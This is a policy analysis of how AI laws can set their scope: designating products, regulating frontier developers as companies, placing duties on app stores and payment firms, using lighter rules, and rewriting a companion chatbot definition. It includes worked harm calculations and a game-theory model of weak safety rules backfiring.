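A legislature can let an official bring products under a rule by naming them. The European Commission can name AI models that fall below its compute threshold. Naming a product can be much faster than passing a law. Congress, for example, took more than a year to respond to Puff Bar's synthetic nicotine. EPIC's model chatbot bill would give a state attorney general a related power to prohibit design features that create an unreasonable risk for minors.

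In the United States, a company could challenge a federal designation in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) explains that courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could reduce the legal risk to a designation by specifying what an agency may designate and on what evidence.

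Clear criteria would also limit favoritism. An official who can regulate one company's product by name can leave a rival's equivalent unregulated, which harms the first company and gives its customers an obvious substitute.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest AI developers as companies instead of model by model. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could then impose duties on all of the developer's models and its internal practices, so a customer who switched to one of its smaller models would still be using a regulated company's product.

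A compute threshold can miss a small but capable model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Yet it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

Regulating companies also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. A developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it discovered, whether or not it had released anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

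US law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies. California's SB 53 is a hybrid, since a developer's revenue matters only if it has trained a model above a compute threshold. Lawfare describes another design, a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that the body's rules would stifle development.

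A company might split itself up to keep each part below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with existing tools, such as the tests in banking law for whether companies are under common control. Such a split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

A rule that covers only the AI developers that spend the most suits risks that only frontier developers can create. It leaves every smaller seller's product available as a substitute, so it would do nothing about a companion site run by one person. Dangerous abilities may also spread to models from companies that spend much less, which is a harder problem that the rule doesn't solve.

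### Duties on app stores, hosts and payment firms

A seller that ignores the law may still need an app store, a web host or a payment processor, and regulators can usually reach those companies more easily. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes such "enabling platforms" among seven types of actor that an AI law can target. It cites the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms, once notified, to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop serving a site that breaks the law.

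EPIC's model bill might cover app stores as well as developers, because it defines a chatbot provider as anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot." A store would then have the same duties as the chatbot's developer, including assessing the chatbot for emotional dependence. A store with thousands of chatbots would probably remove small ones that it couldn't afford to assess, including harmless ones. A court order against one site avoids this problem but takes longer. Neither approach affects a model that someone has already downloaded.

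Wang and colleagues suggest also looking for barriers outside the AI industry. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory equipment whichever model they use, so switching models doesn't help them avoid a rule that makes suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials. The rule could fail if AI helped people use materials that suppliers don't screen, and some harms, such as a chatbot manipulating a lonely teenager, have no similar barrier.

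### Lighter duties that keep users

People have less reason to switch products when a rule barely changes the one they use. Utah regulates AI therapy lightly, so its residents can keep using products that Illinois bans.

A lighter rule can reduce total harm more than a strict one, even if it leaves the regulated product less safe. Suppose 100 people use a product that causes 1 unit of harm per user. A strict rule cuts that to 0.2, but 10 users quit and 30 move to a substitute. A lighter rule cuts it to 0.6, but only 5 quit and 5 move. If the substitute causes 2 units of harm per user, total harm is 72 under the strict rule and 64 under the lighter one. If the substitute causes 1.5, the totals are 57 and 61.5, so the strict rule is better. The totals are equal when the substitute causes about 1.7 units of harm per user.

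Legislators could choose duties so light that they protect almost nobody. SB 243's break reminders, for example, may do little for a teenager who depends on a chatbot.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A weak rule can even make the regulated product less safe, if it binds only one of the companies that build it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The game has four steps:

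1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its safety level, *β*₀.
4. The specialist raises safety to *β*₁, or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue equals final safety and the developer's share is *δ*. The payoffs are:

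Developer: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The table shows the results when the companies share revenue equally.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety level, *β*₀ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety, *β*₁ | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
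| Specialist's payoff | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. If the developer did less, the final product would be less safe and earn less, so the developer has a reason to contribute.

The minimum of 0.49 removes that reason. The developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must now reach 0.49 by itself or lose the business. The specialist barely breaks even but still prefers that to walking away. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, the developer takes 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work. Final safety is still 0.49, and the specialist makes no profit.

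A fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. By the same equations, with an equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would cut final safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, if both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that reduces safety. A minimum at or above that level can't reduce safety this way.

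Setting a minimum level of safety work for both the developer and the specialist can make both companies better off. Each would gain if both did more safety work, but without a rule the specialist would do less than it had promised once the developer had paid for its part. With both minimums in place, each company can rely on the other.

The model has no buyers who choose between substitutes, and it assumes that companies obey the rule. It therefore covers the harm from the regulated product (*c* in the harm formula) but not how many people leave that product. It is still relevant to companion apps built on another company's AI model, because if a law binds only the app, the AI model's developer may leave more of the safety work to a small app company that is less able to do it.

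### Required monitoring of substitutes

Regulators can't tell whether a rule is working if they watch only the products it covers. The Online Safety Act required Ofcom to report on the use of age checks, and Ofcom also tracked sites without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that rules based on technical thresholds include regular reviews from the start. California must already review its frontier AI definitions every year.

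A legislature could link such a review to the regulator's power to designate products. For example, if data showed that minors were moving to a type of chatbot outside the rule, the regulator would have to decide within three months whether to designate it.

The data would have to come from users, because sellers outside the rule have no duty to report. EPIC's model bill would require every provider to publish information about its risk assessment at least quarterly, but a seller that ignored the law would publish nothing. Researchers could collect data from the phones of a panel of volunteers, but that is an intrusive way to study teenagers, especially if researchers also have to read their messages. Monitoring would also detect displacement only after people had moved to substitutes.

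### How wide to make the boundary

A rule that covers more products leaves fewer lawful substitutes, but it also puts duties on harmless products and can send users to sellers who ignore the law.

Suppose a narrow rule covers a product with 100 users. Ten quit, 70 stay at a harm of 0.6 each, and 20 move to a lawful product outside the rule, with a harm of 1.2 each. Total harm is 66. The legislature then extends the rule to the second product, which cuts its harm to 0.6 per user too. If all 20 keep using it, total harm falls to 54. But each one who leaves for a site that ignores the law, with a harm of 3, adds 2.4 to the total. If more than five of the 20 leave, the wider rule is worse than the narrow one, even without counting the burden on harmless products.

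That number depends heavily on enforcement. Britain got the most popular adult sites to introduce age checks. In the US, some sites ignored age-check laws, and a broader definition would have achieved little against them. A regulator that can't enforce a narrow rule should probably fix that before asking for a broader one.

The effects of a rule with broad coverage also depend on its penalties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), most chatbot bills rely on attorneys general and civil penalties, but many would also let individuals sue. A small company with a harmless chatbot might accept some extra paperwork but withdraw the product if anyone could sue.

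### Rewriting a companion chatbot definition

Consider a hypothetical law that defines a companion chatbot as "an AI system marketed for friendship or romance, except a feature within another application." A seller could escape it by changing its advertising or by moving the chatbot into a larger app. A better definition might read:

> This rule covers any AI system that converses with people and can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over several sessions, whatever the system is called and whether or not it is part of another product. It does not cover a system that cannot converse outside a single business task.

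| Product | Narrow definition | Rewritten definition | Who bears the added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app relabeled as a "story partner" | Outside | Covered | Its seller |
| General-purpose chatbot that remembers users | Outside | Covered | Its developer, and adults if the law requires age checks |
| Companion character in a social network | Outside | Covered | The network |
| Language tutor that chats freely and remembers students | Outside | Covered | A mostly harmless business and its students |
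| Bank's help window | Outside | Outside if it discusses only banking | The bank, if it has to prove this |
| Companion app that forgets each conversation | Covered if marketed for friendship | Probably outside | Nobody |
| Foreign companion site that ignores the law | Covered if marketed for friendship | Covered | The regulator, if it enforces the law |
| Open-weight model on a user's own computer | Outside | Outside | Nobody |

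The rewritten definition creates a new loophole, because a seller could remove the chatbot's memory and let users paste in a summary of earlier conversations each time. An anti-avoidance clause could explicitly cover this workaround.

EPIC's definition would close the memory gap by covering any automated system that simulates conversation. But a bank would have to assess its help chat for emotional dependence and publish information about the results every quarter. Members of Congress introduced a federal bill based on the model in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026).

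The language tutor example is the best argument for varying the duties under the rewritten definition. The rule could require every covered chatbot to disclose that it is AI and refer people in crisis to help, but require age checks only for chatbots that express affection, claim to be a friend or contact users unprompted. A tutor could avoid age checks by leaving those features out. A companion app could too, but it would then be a much less effective companion.
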